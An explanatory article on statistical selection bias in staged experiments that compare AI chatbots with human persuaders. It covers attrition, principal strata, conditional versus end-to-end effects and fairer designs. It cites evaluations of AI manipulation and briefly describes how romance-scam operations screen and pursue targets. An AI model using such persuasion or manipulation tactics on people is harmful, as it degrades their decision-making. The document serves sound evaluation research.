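# Selection effects in staged evaluations of AI persuasion and manipulation

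## How staged persuasion tests work and where people drop out

A persuasion experiment measures how far a message or conversation changes what people believe or do. AI companies, universities and government institutes now run these experiments on chatbots, often comparing them with human persuaders on the same task. Many of these experiments are staged evaluations, also called funnel designs, which have several stages and include only some of the original participants in the later ones. To reach the next stage, a participant must meet a condition, called a gate, such as replying to a message, staying in the conversation or reporting trust in the other party.

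Gates between stages can bias the comparison because whether a person passes one can depend on which persuader they met. If a chatbot keeps bored and hostile people who would have dropped out with a human persuader, the two groups at the last stage contain different sorts of people, and part of the difference in their results comes from who stayed.

### Persuasion, manipulation and uplift

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, provides the definitions used in much of this work. Persuasion is its umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways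 likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which means instilling a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion, where a threat leaves no real choice, falls outside persuasion.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are easier to tell apart in theory than in a transcript. In their example, a fitness coach supports the same advice both by citing the proven health benefits of exercise and by shaming the client about her body.

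A later DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), turned the distinction into a test. It treats manipulation as harmful in itself, whether or not it works, because it bypasses a person's reasoning. The researchers search the chatbot's messages for tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and separately measure whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because a changed rating does not show whether facts or fear produced it. Drop-out matters for both measures, since a participant who quits because the chatbot tried to frighten her has experienced the attempt but gives no final rating.

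The persuader is the AI system or human that tries to change the belief or behaviour of another person, the participant. Studies randomly assign participants to groups called arms, for example the AI arm or the human arm. Random assignment means that each participant's arm depends on chance alone, usually through a draw by the study's software.

People use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects these meanings. In AI safety, the word commonly refers to how much more capable a person becomes with access to AI, for instance at building a weapon. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. The guidelines avoid it as a main label because it presumes an improvement. For persuasion tests, the workable meaning is how much more the AI achieves than a stated comparison, usually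 a human persuader, though the difference may be negative. The comparison needs to be stated because an uplift over a set of information cards, which Akbulut and colleagues compare with a chatbot, is a different quantity from an uplift over a trained canvasser.

### One participant's route through a test

Ruth is invented. The procedure she goes through closely follows the one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared chatbots with laypeople, debaters and professional fundraisers. A few features come from other studies.

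The test starts when Ruth sees an invitation to a paid study on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for surveys and experiments. Most members of the site never open the invitation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their studies in set four-hour windows each day so that human persuaders and participants would be online together, which meant that people at work during those hours could not join. The consent page tells Ruth that she will chat with a partner about a policy and may stop when she likes. Some people read this and leave. Ruth then takes an attention check, a question with an obvious right answer that catches people who click at random. Many studies add other screens around this point, such as a bot check or a ban on mobile phones. Ruth passes and rates her agreement with a charge for driving into the city centre at 30 out of 100.

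Everyone lost so far left before being assigned to an arm or meeting a persuader, so their absence narrows the range of people the results apply to but does not bias the comparison between arms.

Now the software makes its draw, and Ruth lands in the human arm. She belongs to that arm from this moment, whatever happens next.

Participants then wait to be matched with a persuader. The wait can be longer in the human arms, because a chatbot can talk to any number of people at once, while a human persuader has to be logged in and free. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform for live experiments on which participants can wait in a lobby until the experimenter moves them into a group, and a timeout commonly removes anyone still unmatched. Some participants give up while waiting. Like people who decline consent, unmatched participants leave without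 talking to anyone, but they leave after assignment, and their arm affects whether they leave. Researchers therefore can't know whether these losses altered their comparison unless they check. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants in the human arms were matched less often because human persuaders were less available. The team reports that neither the lower matching rate nor the longer wait altered its comparison.

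Other participants drop out during the conversation. Ruth may end it after the second exchange, and the software closes it if either side is silent for four minutes, so a distracted persuader can end a participant's run just as a bored participant can. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model to screen participants for engagement and excluded those who failed. All these losses occur after assignment, and engagement screens need close scrutiny whenever the answers being judged could reflect how interesting the persuader was.

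Ruth stays to the end, rates the driving charge again, and is asked to give part of her bonus payment to a campaign for it. She says no. Her refusal counts as an outcome, whereas a participant who closes the browser when the request appears has dropped out. Some designs make a second request only of people who agree to the first. In the public-policy task that Akbulut and colleagues ran, only participants who were willing to sign a petition were asked whether they would also write a statement of support. Anyone who compares the statements across arms is therefore comparing groups that the persuasion itself helped select.

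Six weeks later, the researchers email Ruth to ask her to rate the driving charge again. She has forgotten the study and deletes the email. Dropout at follow-up also happens after assignment, and it can be high simply because time has passed. It can bias the comparison if the earlier conversation affects who comes back, for example if people who enjoyed talking to their partner are more likely to open the email.

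### What random assignment covers

Random assignment doesn't depend on how stubborn, lonely or well informed anyone is, so with enough people it spreads such traits about evenly between the arms, including traits nobody thought to measure. Small groups can still differ by luck, and statistical methods can account for that. Because the arms start out alike, a difference in outcomes larger than luck would produce must come from what the study did to each arm.

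Random assignment makes the groups comparable, on average, at the time of assignment. If people then leave for reasons connected with their arm, chance alone no longer determines who is in each group. Suppose that impatient people are also hard to persuade, and that participants wait for a human partner but not for an AI. Many impatient people will leave the human arm and stay in the AI arm. The human persuaders will then have an easier audience, and comparing only the people who finished would overstate how persuasive they are relative to the AI. The bias can also favour the AI, for example if a chatbot's long messages drive sceptics away.

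Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the problem with an imaginary civics class meant to raise voter turnout. A random half of the students take the class. Afterwards, a researcher compares turnout only among students with low interest in politics. The class has already raised the interest of the students who were easiest to interest, who tend to come from better-off families, so they are left out of the comparison. The taught students who remain are the least likely to vote with or without the class, while the untaught group still includes many who are easier to interest. The comparison can therefore make a class that raised turnout appear to have lowered it.

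In a simpler case, people drop out by not replying to a message. Coppock (2019) discusses experiments in which researchers email public officials under different names and compare how friendly the replies are. Researchers can measure friendliness only for officials who reply, and the name an official sees affects whether they do.

Differential attrition is drop-out that differs between arms, in either the number or the kind of people who leave. Even when each arm loses ten people, the arms may no longer be comparable if impatient people leave one and sceptical people leave the other.

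The safest approach is to analyze everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. The guidelines for AI trials call the resulting estimate the intent-to-treat effect. Ruth, who was assigned to talk to a human, would stay in the human arm even if no human had become available. This is easy enough when the outcome is a donation, because someone who left before the request gave nothing, but it is much harder when the outcome is a belief, because nobody knows what rating that person would have given.

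Researchers often remove people during analysis, long after the experiment has ended, so it can be hard to tell whether a loss should count as happening before or after assignment. The test is whether the assigned arm could have influenced the reason for removal, whenever the removal took place. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which studies conversations between chatbots and people who believe a conspiracy theory, gives enough detail to check. Its second study began with 2,082 people and analysed 903. It lost 483 for using a mobile device and another 136 who never reached assignment. The team removed a further 510 after assignment because of answers they had given before it: they had described no conspiracy theory, believed theirs too weakly, or said that the AI's summary of their belief was wrong. Removing them doesn't bias the comparison between arms, because the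 arm couldn't have affected those earlier answers. Another 24 failed attention checks. The remaining 26 gave no final rating, and they are the ones whose departure a persuader might have caused.

Their first study contains a subtler case. Participants stayed in the analysis only if they rated their belief at or above the midpoint of the scale. The paper correctly describes this rating as taken before treatment, but in one arm it came earlier in the questionnaire. The assigned arm could therefore affect, if only slightly, who met this threshold before any conversation began.

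Medicine has a standard way to report where people drop out of a trial. The flow diagram in CONSORT (2025), the reporting guideline for randomised trials, has one box for people excluded before randomisation and separate boxes for those lost afterwards in each arm. The reasons are also on the CONSORT checklist of items to report.

### Selecting persuaders, messages and models

A staged evaluation can filter persuaders, topics and strategies as well as participants. Before the main experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held an elimination tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. Their debaters voted on which policies to argue. The team instructed the chatbots to rely on information, a strategy that earlier research had found effective.

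These choices do not affect random assignment, since every arm still draws on the same pool of participants, but they change what the arms represent. The test compares a chatbot given a well-tested instruction with people who won their places, rather than AI with humans in general. That comparison is reasonable as long as the conclusion states it. Persuaders can also drop out. Of the 56 debaters in the first study, 43 returned for the second, and randomly assigning participants does not ensure that those 43 resemble the 13 who did not return.

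AI models are filtered too, because some tests cost much more than others. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen ranks the methods. The cheapest tests check whether a model refuses to influence people when told to. Next come conversations with simulated users, where software plays the human, then attacks by expert testers and the monitoring of real chat logs. Randomised trials with human participants are the most demanding. An organisation that uses the less demanding tests to choose models for human trials will learn a good deal about the models that seemed persuasive in simulation, but almost nothing about one that failed to persuade simulated users and would have persuaded real people.

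### Why run tests in stages at all

The cheap screens come first partly to save money. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour and their participants about £12. At those rates, it would be wasteful for a canvasser to spend a quarter of an hour on someone who is clicking at random.

Ethics is another reason to test in stages. Akbulut and colleagues hold that researchers cannot defend inducing real harm in an experiment, so they use small stand-ins: a petition, a few pounds of bonus money, and food supplements that do not exist, followed by a compulsory debriefing. Stages let a team move from a rating to a stated intention to a small sum of money, and stop well short of anything harmful. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that DeepMind is still exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations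 about deeply held personal beliefs. Participants must also be free to quit, even though the resulting drop-out leaves gaps in the data.

Staging can also make a test more realistic, because much influence outside the laboratory comes in steps. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people from inside romance-scam operations and describes three phases: mass messages to strangers, weeks of building trust, and a push to invest in a fake scheme. Building trust takes a great deal of labour, so operators find out early about a target's money and loneliness and drop the unpromising ones. Herley explains the economics in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* Targets who take up effort and yield nothing are a cost to the attacker, so profit depends on telling viable targets from the rest. Choosing whom to pursue is therefore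 part of such a persuader's skill, and an experiment doesn't test it if the software assigns every persuader the next person in the queue.

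## Deciding which difference between AI and human to measure

Alongside their interviews about romance scams, Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long texting study in which each of 22 participants had one human partner and one AI partner posing as human. Participants complied with a task for the AI 46% of the time and for the human 18% of the time. Evaluators can calculate such a rate as a share of everyone who began or only of those still texting when the request came, and their choice can reverse whether the AI or the human has the higher rate.

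### Four quantities

Suppose a test has one gate, followed by a request that participants comply with or refuse. Let S = 1 for people who pass the gate and S = 0 for people who don't. Let Y = 1 for people who comply and Y = 0 for everyone else, including those who never reached the request. P stands for a share and the vertical bar means "among", so P(Y = 1 | AI) is the share of the AI arm that complies.

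The end-to-end effect counts everyone assigned to each arm:

P(Y = 1 | AI) − P(Y = 1 | human)

The difference in pass rates also counts everyone, but stops at the gate:

P(S = 1 | AI) − P(S = 1 | human)

The conditional comparison leaves out everyone who failed the gate:

P(Y = 1 | AI, S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | human, S = 1)

The effect on always-passers involves something no study observes, namely how each participant would have behaved with the other persuader. Write S(AI) for whether a given person would pass if she met the AI, S(human) for whether she would pass if she met the human, and Y(AI) and Y(human) in the same way. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. An always-passer is someone for whom S(AI) and S(human) both equal 1, and the effect is:

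P(Y(AI) = 1 | always-passers) − P(Y(human) = 1 | always-passers)

The first three are related because end-to-end success in either arm is the product of the stage rates. This holds for any number of gates, since each stage's denominator is the previous stage's numerator and the two cancel. If 400 of 1,000 people pass and 130 of those 400 comply, end-to-end success is 400/1,000 × 130/400 = 130/1,000.

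After the first gate, "pass rate" can mean two things. At the third gate, for example, it can be the share of everyone assigned who clear that gate, or the share of only those who cleared the second. Random assignment protects the rate among everyone assigned from selection bias, because it compares whole arms. The rate among those who cleared the second gate can be biased, because the people who got that far may differ between arms.

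### The credulous and the sceptical

In a hypothetical test, a human and an AI each try to persuade 1,000 people, half of them credulous and half sceptical. Among those who reach the final stage, 40% of the credulous and 10% of the sceptical comply, whether the human or the AI asks. The two persuaders are equally skilled at the final request and differ only in whom they get that far. The human gets 60% of the credulous and 20% of the sceptical to the final stage, and the AI gets 80% and 60%.

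| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous people who pass, of 500 | 300 | 400 |
| Sceptical people who pass, of 500 | 100 | 300 |
| All who pass, of 1,000 | 400 | 700 |
| Credulous people who comply | 120 | 160 |
| Sceptical people who comply | 10 | 30 |
| All who comply | 130 | 190 |
| Compliance among those who passed | 32.5% | 27.1% |
| Compliance among everyone assigned | 13% | 19% |

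The AI looks 5.4 points worse than the human among the people who remain at the last stage, but it is 6 points better end to end. Both figures are correct. They differ because most sceptics say no, and the AI brought 300 of them to the last stage while the human brought 100.

The AI and the human are equally skilled at the last step here, so the conditional comparison reflects only this difference in mix. Credulous people make up 75% of those who remain with the human and 57.1% of those who remain with the AI. The two types' compliance rates differ by 30 points, and 0.30 × (57.1 − 75) gives the −5.4 points. Montgomery and colleagues derive more generally that the distortion equals a hidden trait's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference between the arms in the trait's average level after selection. They add that the distortion can be any size and in either direction, and that the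 researchers may never have measured the trait.

The AI's end-to-end rate is 1.46 times the human's, which the product rule splits into ratios of 1.75 at the gate and 0.84 at the request. The AI is no worse than the human at closing, even though its rate at the request is 16% lower. The split is correct, but it doesn't explain why the second ratio is below one.

The mix of credulous and sceptical people can also hide a real advantage. If the AI were a fifth more effective at the final request with both types, 48% of the credulous and 12% of the sceptical would comply. That is 228 of the 700 people who reached the AI's last stage, or 32.6%, against the human's 32.5%. An evaluator looking only at the last stage would report a tie, even though the AI had succeeded with 22.8% of everyone assigned to it and the human with 13%.

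### When the bias runs the other way

Suppose instead that the AI's long messages drive sceptics off. Both persuaders carry 60% of the credulous past the gate, but the human also carries 60% of the sceptical and the AI only 20%. For both persuaders, compliance at the last stage is again 40% among the credulous and 10% among the sceptical. The human ends with 150 of 600 (25%) and the AI with 130 of 400 (32.5%). The AI's rate among those who remain is 7.5 points higher only because it lost 200 more sceptics at the gate, and it persuaded 20 fewer people overall.

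Some persuaders, like Herley's scammers, deliberately put off sceptics, and ranking persuaders by conditional rates would put those who did this most aggressively at the top. Such rates may fairly measure how well persuaders sort people, but they greatly overstate how well they persuade.

Selection can bias the comparison even when the human and the AI have equal pass rates. Suppose each arm starts with 500 credulous and 500 sceptical people, and the human and the AI are equally skilled at the request, so that 40% of the credulous people who reach it comply and 10% of the sceptical people do. If the human gets 80% of the credulous and 20% of the sceptical through the earlier stage, and the AI gets 50% of each group through, then 500 people pass in each arm and a check for unequal drop-out finds nothing. Yet 170 of the human's 500 comply (34%), compared with 125 of the AI's 500 (25%).

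The end-to-end effect in this case also favours the human, by 4.5 points. When pass rates are equal, the conditional difference is the end-to-end effect divided by the common pass rate, so both have the same sign. It would be wrong to credit the human with a better final request, because the human's advantage came from keeping more of the people who were likely to say yes.

### Why random assignment stops protecting the comparison

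Passing the gate is a consequence of the treatment, so selecting people by it (conditioning on a post-treatment variable) undoes part of what random assignment achieved. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin gave the now standard account in 2002 under the name principal stratification, and Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains it. The AI's last stage consists of people with S(AI) = 1, and the human's consists of people with S(human) = 1. If the persuader affects who passes, these are different sets of people, and the difference between their averages is not a causal effect for any group.

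Frangakis and Rubin sort people by both potential outcomes, which gives four groups, or principal strata: always-passers, people who pass only with the AI, people who pass only with the human, and never-passers. Each person belongs to a stratum before the software randomly assigns her to an arm, so the assignment spreads the strata evenly between the arms, and a comparison within one stratum compares similar people. But only always-passers would reach the request in both arms, so they are the only people who have two potential answers to compare.

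If everyone who passes the gate with the human in the original example would also have passed with the AI, each arm starts with 400 always-passers, 300 people who pass only with the AI and 300 never-passers. The human's last stage then contains only the 400 always-passers, while the AI's also contains the 300 who pass only with the AI, 200 of whom are sceptics. If, within each type, always-passers comply as readily as anyone else, the compliance rate is 32.5% among always-passers in both arms and only 20% among those who pass only with the AI. The AI's overall rate is therefore 27.1%, but the effect on always-passers is zero. In the version with the more skilful AI, that effect is 6.5 points in the AI's favour.

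That sum is possible only because the strata in the example are known. A real evaluator sees 700 people in the AI's last stage and can't tell which 400 would also have stayed with a human. She can measure the average rate across all 700, but she can't separate the rate for those 400 from the rate for the other 300, even with more participants. Without further assumptions, the data can only narrow the effect on always-passers to a range, which Lee bounds estimate.

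Monotonicity, the assumption that nobody passes only with the human, also needs defending case by case. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the equivalent assumption about remote care for older patients, which plausibly does not shorten lives. The assumption is less plausible for chatbots, since some people will leave as soon as they suspect a machine but would have stayed for a person. Without monotonicity, pass rates of 40% and 70% are consistent with always-passers being anywhere from 10% to 40% of participants. In the case where the pass rates are equal but different people pass in each arm, monotonicity must be false, because if it held, the same people would pass in both.

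Adding a second gate raises the number of strata from four to nine, since each person could stop at any of three points with either persuader. The group of always-passers also changes at every gate. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) defines the medical equivalent, patients who would survive under either treatment, separately at each point in time, and warns that they may differ substantially from the patients who entered the trial. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, conclude that one should not compare such effects across time points, because each concerns a different hidden group. An AI's advantage among always-passers could therefore grow from the second gate to the third without the AI getting better as the conversation goes on.

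The hazard ratio in medical statistics is closely related to the stage-by-stage comparison. It compares the risk of an event in each period among those who have not yet had it. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, construct a cancer trial in which a drug cuts the yearly risk of recurrence or death from 5% to 2.5% for half the patients. The other half have a 10% risk with or without the drug. The drug's effect on each kind of patient never changes, yet the ratio for the whole group falls from 0.83 in the first year to about 0.78 in the fifth, because low-risk patients make up a growing share of those remaining, and that share grows faster in the treated group. A turn-by-turn comparison of chatbot and human drop-out rates would drift in the same way.

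### Two experiments where the choice mattered

An experiment by Montgomery and colleagues shows how much this can matter in real data. They showed about 1,200 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado judge. Half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. The extra sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale, which is unsurprising in a sample that leaned Democratic.

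The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to the judge's ideology, using a question asked after the biography. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 among those who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Both estimates were highly significant but biased. Reading about Trump made people see the judge as more conservative, so those who still felt close to her in the endorsement group were about a point more conservative, on a seven-point scale, than those who felt close to her in the other group. A common gate in persuasion tests selects participants in a similar way, by whether they report trust in their partner.

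*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) gives an example in which all four quantities come from one dataset. White, Nathan and Faller had emailed US election officials a question about voter ID, using Latino or non-Latino white names. Replying was the gate and a friendly reply was the outcome. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others, a pass-rate difference of 5.7 points. Among officials who replied, the Latino names got friendly answers 3.5 points less often, with a confidence interval that included zero. Counting a missing reply as not friendly gives the end-to-end effect, a clear deficit of 6.1 points for the Latino names. Among officials who would have answered either name, the data were consistent with a Latino name making a friendly reply anywhere from 66 points less likely to 65 points more likely.

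Here the conditional comparison understated the discrimination, and a reader who saw only that figure might have concluded that officials treated the two names similarly. The range for always-responders was too wide to be useful. This is not rare, and it is a reason to check how much can be learned from the data about the always-passer effect before basing an evaluation on it.

Researchers often make this error. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014 had conditioned on something the treatment could have affected. Coppock found that seven of 20 experiments on legislators and nine of 29 on employers analysed only those who replied.

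Splitting participants by a trait measured before assignment leaves each subgroup randomly divided between the arms. Akbulut and colleagues split people by their initial belief. They use those who start out opposed to the persuader's goal to measure whether beliefs flip, and those who start out neutral or in favour to measure whether beliefs strengthen. But asking about a trait first may change how people respond to what follows, a risk that *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses. For example, a participant who has just answered ten questions about how trusting she is may be on her guard when she starts talking to the chatbot.

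### Matching the quantity to the question

The end-to-end effect is the right measure of the total harm an AI could do if it took over a persuader's work. In the original example, using the AI in place of the human produces 60 more victims per 1,000 people approached, and those 60 are harmed whether the AI was good at opening conversations or at finishing them. An evaluator who reported only the last stage would have called this AI weaker than the human.

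A team deciding where to put a safeguard should begin with the differences in pass rates, each taken over everyone assigned. In the example, the AI's whole advantage by this measure is at the gate, which suggests measures that act early, such as a label telling people that they are talking to a machine. But the number of people a safeguard turns away at the gate is a poor guide to how much compliance it prevents. Suppose a warning makes 200 of the AI's 300 remaining sceptics leave. The last stage shrinks from 700 people to 500, a drop of 29%, while the number who comply falls from 190 to 170, or 11%. A warning that made 100 of the credulous leave instead would prevent twice as much compliance while turning away half as many people. A safeguard can also work at a step where the AI has no advantage. A delay on payments that stopped a third of compliance at the last step would bring the AI's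 total down from 190 to about 127, slightly below the human's.

Skill at a single step is the hardest difference to isolate. Unlike the conditional comparison, the effect on always-passers holds the people constant, but it still compares everything the AI did from the start with everything the human did. If the AI built more trust before the gate and that trust made always-passers comply more readily, the measured difference would reflect the trust as well as the quality of the final request.

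Zhao and colleagues describe an alternative called a separable effect, which treats an intervention as two components, one that acts on survival and one that acts directly on the outcome, and varies the second while holding the first fixed. In persuasion, this means having the same persuader bring everyone to the final request and varying only who makes it. In the example, people whom the human brought that far would comply at 32.5% whether the AI or the human then asked, and people whom the AI brought would comply at 27.1% either way, so the difference in skill at the final request is zero in both cases. In medicine the two components are often hypothetical, because a drug is a single pill, but an evaluator can create this comparison by having one persuader open the conversation and another make the request. The result may still depend on who opened the conversation, since a request that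 works after an hour of friendly chat can fail after a stiff one.

The always-passer effect also has critics. Zhao and colleagues note that it concerns an unobserved group, often healthier than the patients a doctor has to treat, and that advice based on it is hard to apply to any individual. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the group may be tiny or empty, in which case its role in a decision is unclear. This objection is strongest for AI evaluations with strict gates. If 5% of people stay with the human to the end and 8% stay with the AI, always-passers are at most 5% of participants, and a finding about them is weak evidence about the public.

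### Whether to report conditional comparisons

There are good reasons to report the conditional rates. They accurately describe each arm, and some people need that description. A bank that sees only customers who have reached the payment screen wants to know what share of them pay. An operator who uses an AI to open conversations and scarce human workers to finish them also needs the conditional rate. If each final conversation takes an hour, the workers average one success every 3.1 hours with people a human brought forward and one every 3.7 hours with people the AI brought forward. The choice of opener caused that difference, even though the difference isn't an effect on any particular person.

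The end-to-end difference is also awkward to measure for some outcomes. A missing donation can count as zero, but scoring a missing trust rating as zero would treat everyone who left as having the lowest possible trust. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they measure quality of life and some patients die. Zhao and colleagues observe that any value chosen for those patients is open to dispute. A researcher may therefore feel that she can honestly compare only the people who remain.

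Others restrict the analysis because they want the effect on people who were paying attention, and they reasonably argue that including everyone dilutes the result with participants who never took in the message. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) accept this goal but reject the usual method of keeping only participants who pass attention checks. These checks misclassify people, and a check given after treatment may misclassify them differently in each arm. In an experiment on how news coverage frames a Ku Klux Klan rally, they estimate a larger effect among attentive readers than in the full sample or among those who passed the checks. Their method needs at least three separate checks whose errors are unrelated once attentiveness, treatment and background traits are taken into account, and few chatbot studies include that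 many.

The objection to conditional comparisons is that readers mistake them for effects. A sentence such as "among participants who stayed, the AI was less persuasive" seems to describe the AI, but the worked example shows that the difference can come entirely from who stayed. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026) makes the more fundamental objection that a comparison among survivors has no defined causal target until someone refines the question. The usual safeguards don't solve this problem. A significance test on the 5.4-point gap would only assess whether chance could have produced it, and with a large enough sample would confidently rule chance out.

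The reasons for reporting the conditional figures support printing the rate for each arm. They don't require subtracting one rate from the other and presenting the result as the AI's uplift, unless hardly anyone fails the gate or the persuader plainly can't affect who does. A results line could report 190 of the 700 people who passed the gate, out of 1,000 who started, for the AI, and 130 of 400, out of 1,000, for the human. This gives the bank and the operator the conditional rates they need and lets other readers calculate the end-to-end effect.

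## Placing the randomisation and choosing whom to carry forward

The false 5.4-point gap between the AI and the human arose because participants were randomised before the gate but compared after it. Designers of a staged evaluation can move the randomisation, repeat it, or change what happens to people who fail the gate. Most of these repairs reduce the number of participants.

### Gate first, then randomise

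The simplest option is to screen people before randomisation and assign only those who pass, so that no persuader can affect who is screened out. In the second experiment of *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), on how visual framing affects the perceived competence of congresswomen, people who failed an audio check twice left before assignment. The paper's sample-flow table shows that this had little effect on the sample. Of 3,864 completed responses, 18 ended before randomisation, one was a duplicate, and the remaining 3,845 people entered the arms.

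*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) also screened participants after randomisation. Participants had to pass a comprehension check on the rules under which they would receive advice, which differed between arms. The paper defends this by noting that the same criterion applied to everyone, and that the 213 control and 242 treated participants who remained did not differ significantly in financial expertise, initial confidence or initial accuracy. This is weak reassurance because the arms answered questions about different rules, so the same person could have passed one check and failed the other. With groups this small, a test would also miss a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 40% of the time. Requiring everyone to pass a check on both sets of rules before randomisation would have removed the problem.

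Screening first narrows the population, sometimes unintentionally. Nakamura and Imai reanalyse a media-literacy experiment in which readers answered three comprehension questions. About 82% passed each question and 66% passed all three. If the same people had failed every time, 82% would have passed all three, and if the failures had been unrelated, 56% would have. So a screen that requires every answer to be correct excludes many people who missed only one. These questions came after the treatment, but a screen before it can exclude people in the same way. Early checks may also prime participants.

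The larger limitation is that some gates, such as trust in a partner, can only be measured after participants have met a persuader. A team can work around this by using the same opener, perhaps a fixed script, to bring everyone to the gate and then randomising them, but the results then apply only to people who trust that opener.

### Randomise at the start and measure everyone

The second design keeps the gate but collects the final outcome from everyone, including people who did not pass it. This works well when the outcome is an action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. Willing participants could go to a separate page to enter a name and email address, and only those who completed every step counted as signers. Someone who agreed in the chat but abandoned the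 form counted as a refusal, so the gate did not create a selection effect.

Comparing whole arms dilutes the measured effect when some people never receive the treatment. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, give the example of canvassers who reach only 20% of the people they look for. A 5-point effect on those people becomes a 1-point difference between whole arms. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 80,000 survey responses, against 3,200 if the canvassers reached everyone. At the paper's example prices, the cost rises from $20,800 to $520,000. In general, the number of people needed is proportional to 1/A², where A is the share who actually receive the treatment.

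To measure beliefs, researchers need answers from the people who left. Broockman and colleagues recommend recruiting people to an online survey before any persuasion. Response rates to a first telephone survey in rich countries are typically below 10%, whereas about 75% of those who had completed an online baseline answered again. The baseline answers also make it easier to detect differential attrition. In the paper's canvassing experiment, the survey came from a university and the canvassers from a campaigning organisation, so people annoyed by a canvasser had less reason to ignore the survey. A chatbot study can similarly encourage responses by paying people to answer the final question even if they quit.

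### Randomise again at each gate

A study can leave a gate that involves the persuader in place if the software randomises again among the people who pass. In the credulous-and-sceptical example, 400 people pass with the human and 700 with the AI. If the software assigns all 1,100 at random to a persuader for the final request, both persuaders face the same mix and both get 29.1% to comply. The comparison is fair, but the 29.1% describes a pool whose mix depends on the study having given each opener 1,000 people.

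The software can make the second draw in advance, provided nobody sees the result too soon. Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, makes this point about recruitment, where assignment may come before a person decides to take part as long as neither she nor the researcher knows the result. In a staged test, the opener shouldn't know it either, because a human opener who learns that a chatbot will take over might stop trying.

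Repeated draws also change the statistical test. A randomisation test reshuffles the arm labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) deals with studies in which earlier assignments affect who joins later. In such studies, the test has to hold the set of people who joined fixed. To test the final request, the team would therefore keep the 1,100 people and their openers as they are and reshuffle only the second label. If the team also used first-stage results to choose what to test next, such as by dropping a weak persuader, the test must account for that choice, because otherwise the team would be using the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it.

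The sample shrinks quickly from stage to stage. If 40% of people pass each of three stages, 64 of the original 1,000 remain, and the final randomisation assigns 32 to each of the two persuaders.

### Cross the opener with the closer

A fresh draw at the gate produces four groups when the researchers keep track of who opened each conversation. Half the people whom the human brought through hear the final request from a human and half from the AI, and the same goes for the people the AI brought through. With 1,000 people per opener, the example gives:

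| | Human makes the request | AI makes the request |
|---|---|---|
| The human brought them through | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 65 of 200 (32.5%) |
| The AI brought them through | 95 of 350 (27.1%) | 95 of 350 (27.1%) |

Within each row, both persuaders face the same audience and succeed at the same rate, so the false gap disappears. An ordinary two-arm test fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the 5.4-point gap is the difference between them. The difference down a column is the opener's effect, which reflects both which people it kept and any effect it had on them. Multiplying each row's rate by its opener's pass rate still gives the end-to-end rates of 13% and 19%.

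The crossed design also detects skill that a two-arm test misses. If the AI were a fifth more effective at the final request, it would win 78 of 200 against 65 of 200 in the top row, an advantage of 6.5 points, and 114 of 350 against 95 of 350 in the bottom row, an advantage of 5.4 points. The standard errors, which measure how much each advantage typically varies by chance, are about 4.7 and 3.4 points, so neither row would be convincing alone. The pooled advantage is a little over twice its standard error.

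Economists have used the same logic on loans. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender that mailed 58,000 offers at randomly chosen interest rates. Borrowers who accepted then learned their actual rate, which was drawn separately and never exceeded the offer. Comparing borrowers who accepted different offers but got the same rate shows how the offer affected who borrowed, and comparing those who accepted the same offer but got different rates shows the effect of the rate itself. Just over 4,000 people accepted, about 7% of those mailed, according to an early draft. The published version (2009) gives a rough estimate that 13% to 21% of default came from moral hazard, meaning the way the loan terms changed borrowers' behaviour, and reports weaker evidence for hidden differences between borrowers.

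A loan experiment changes terms on paper, but a persuasion test changes who or what the participant is talking to, and the participant may notice. The fair procedure is to hand over the conversation in all four cells, even when the type of persuader stays the same. In those cases, a different human or a fresh AI session takes over with the transcript.

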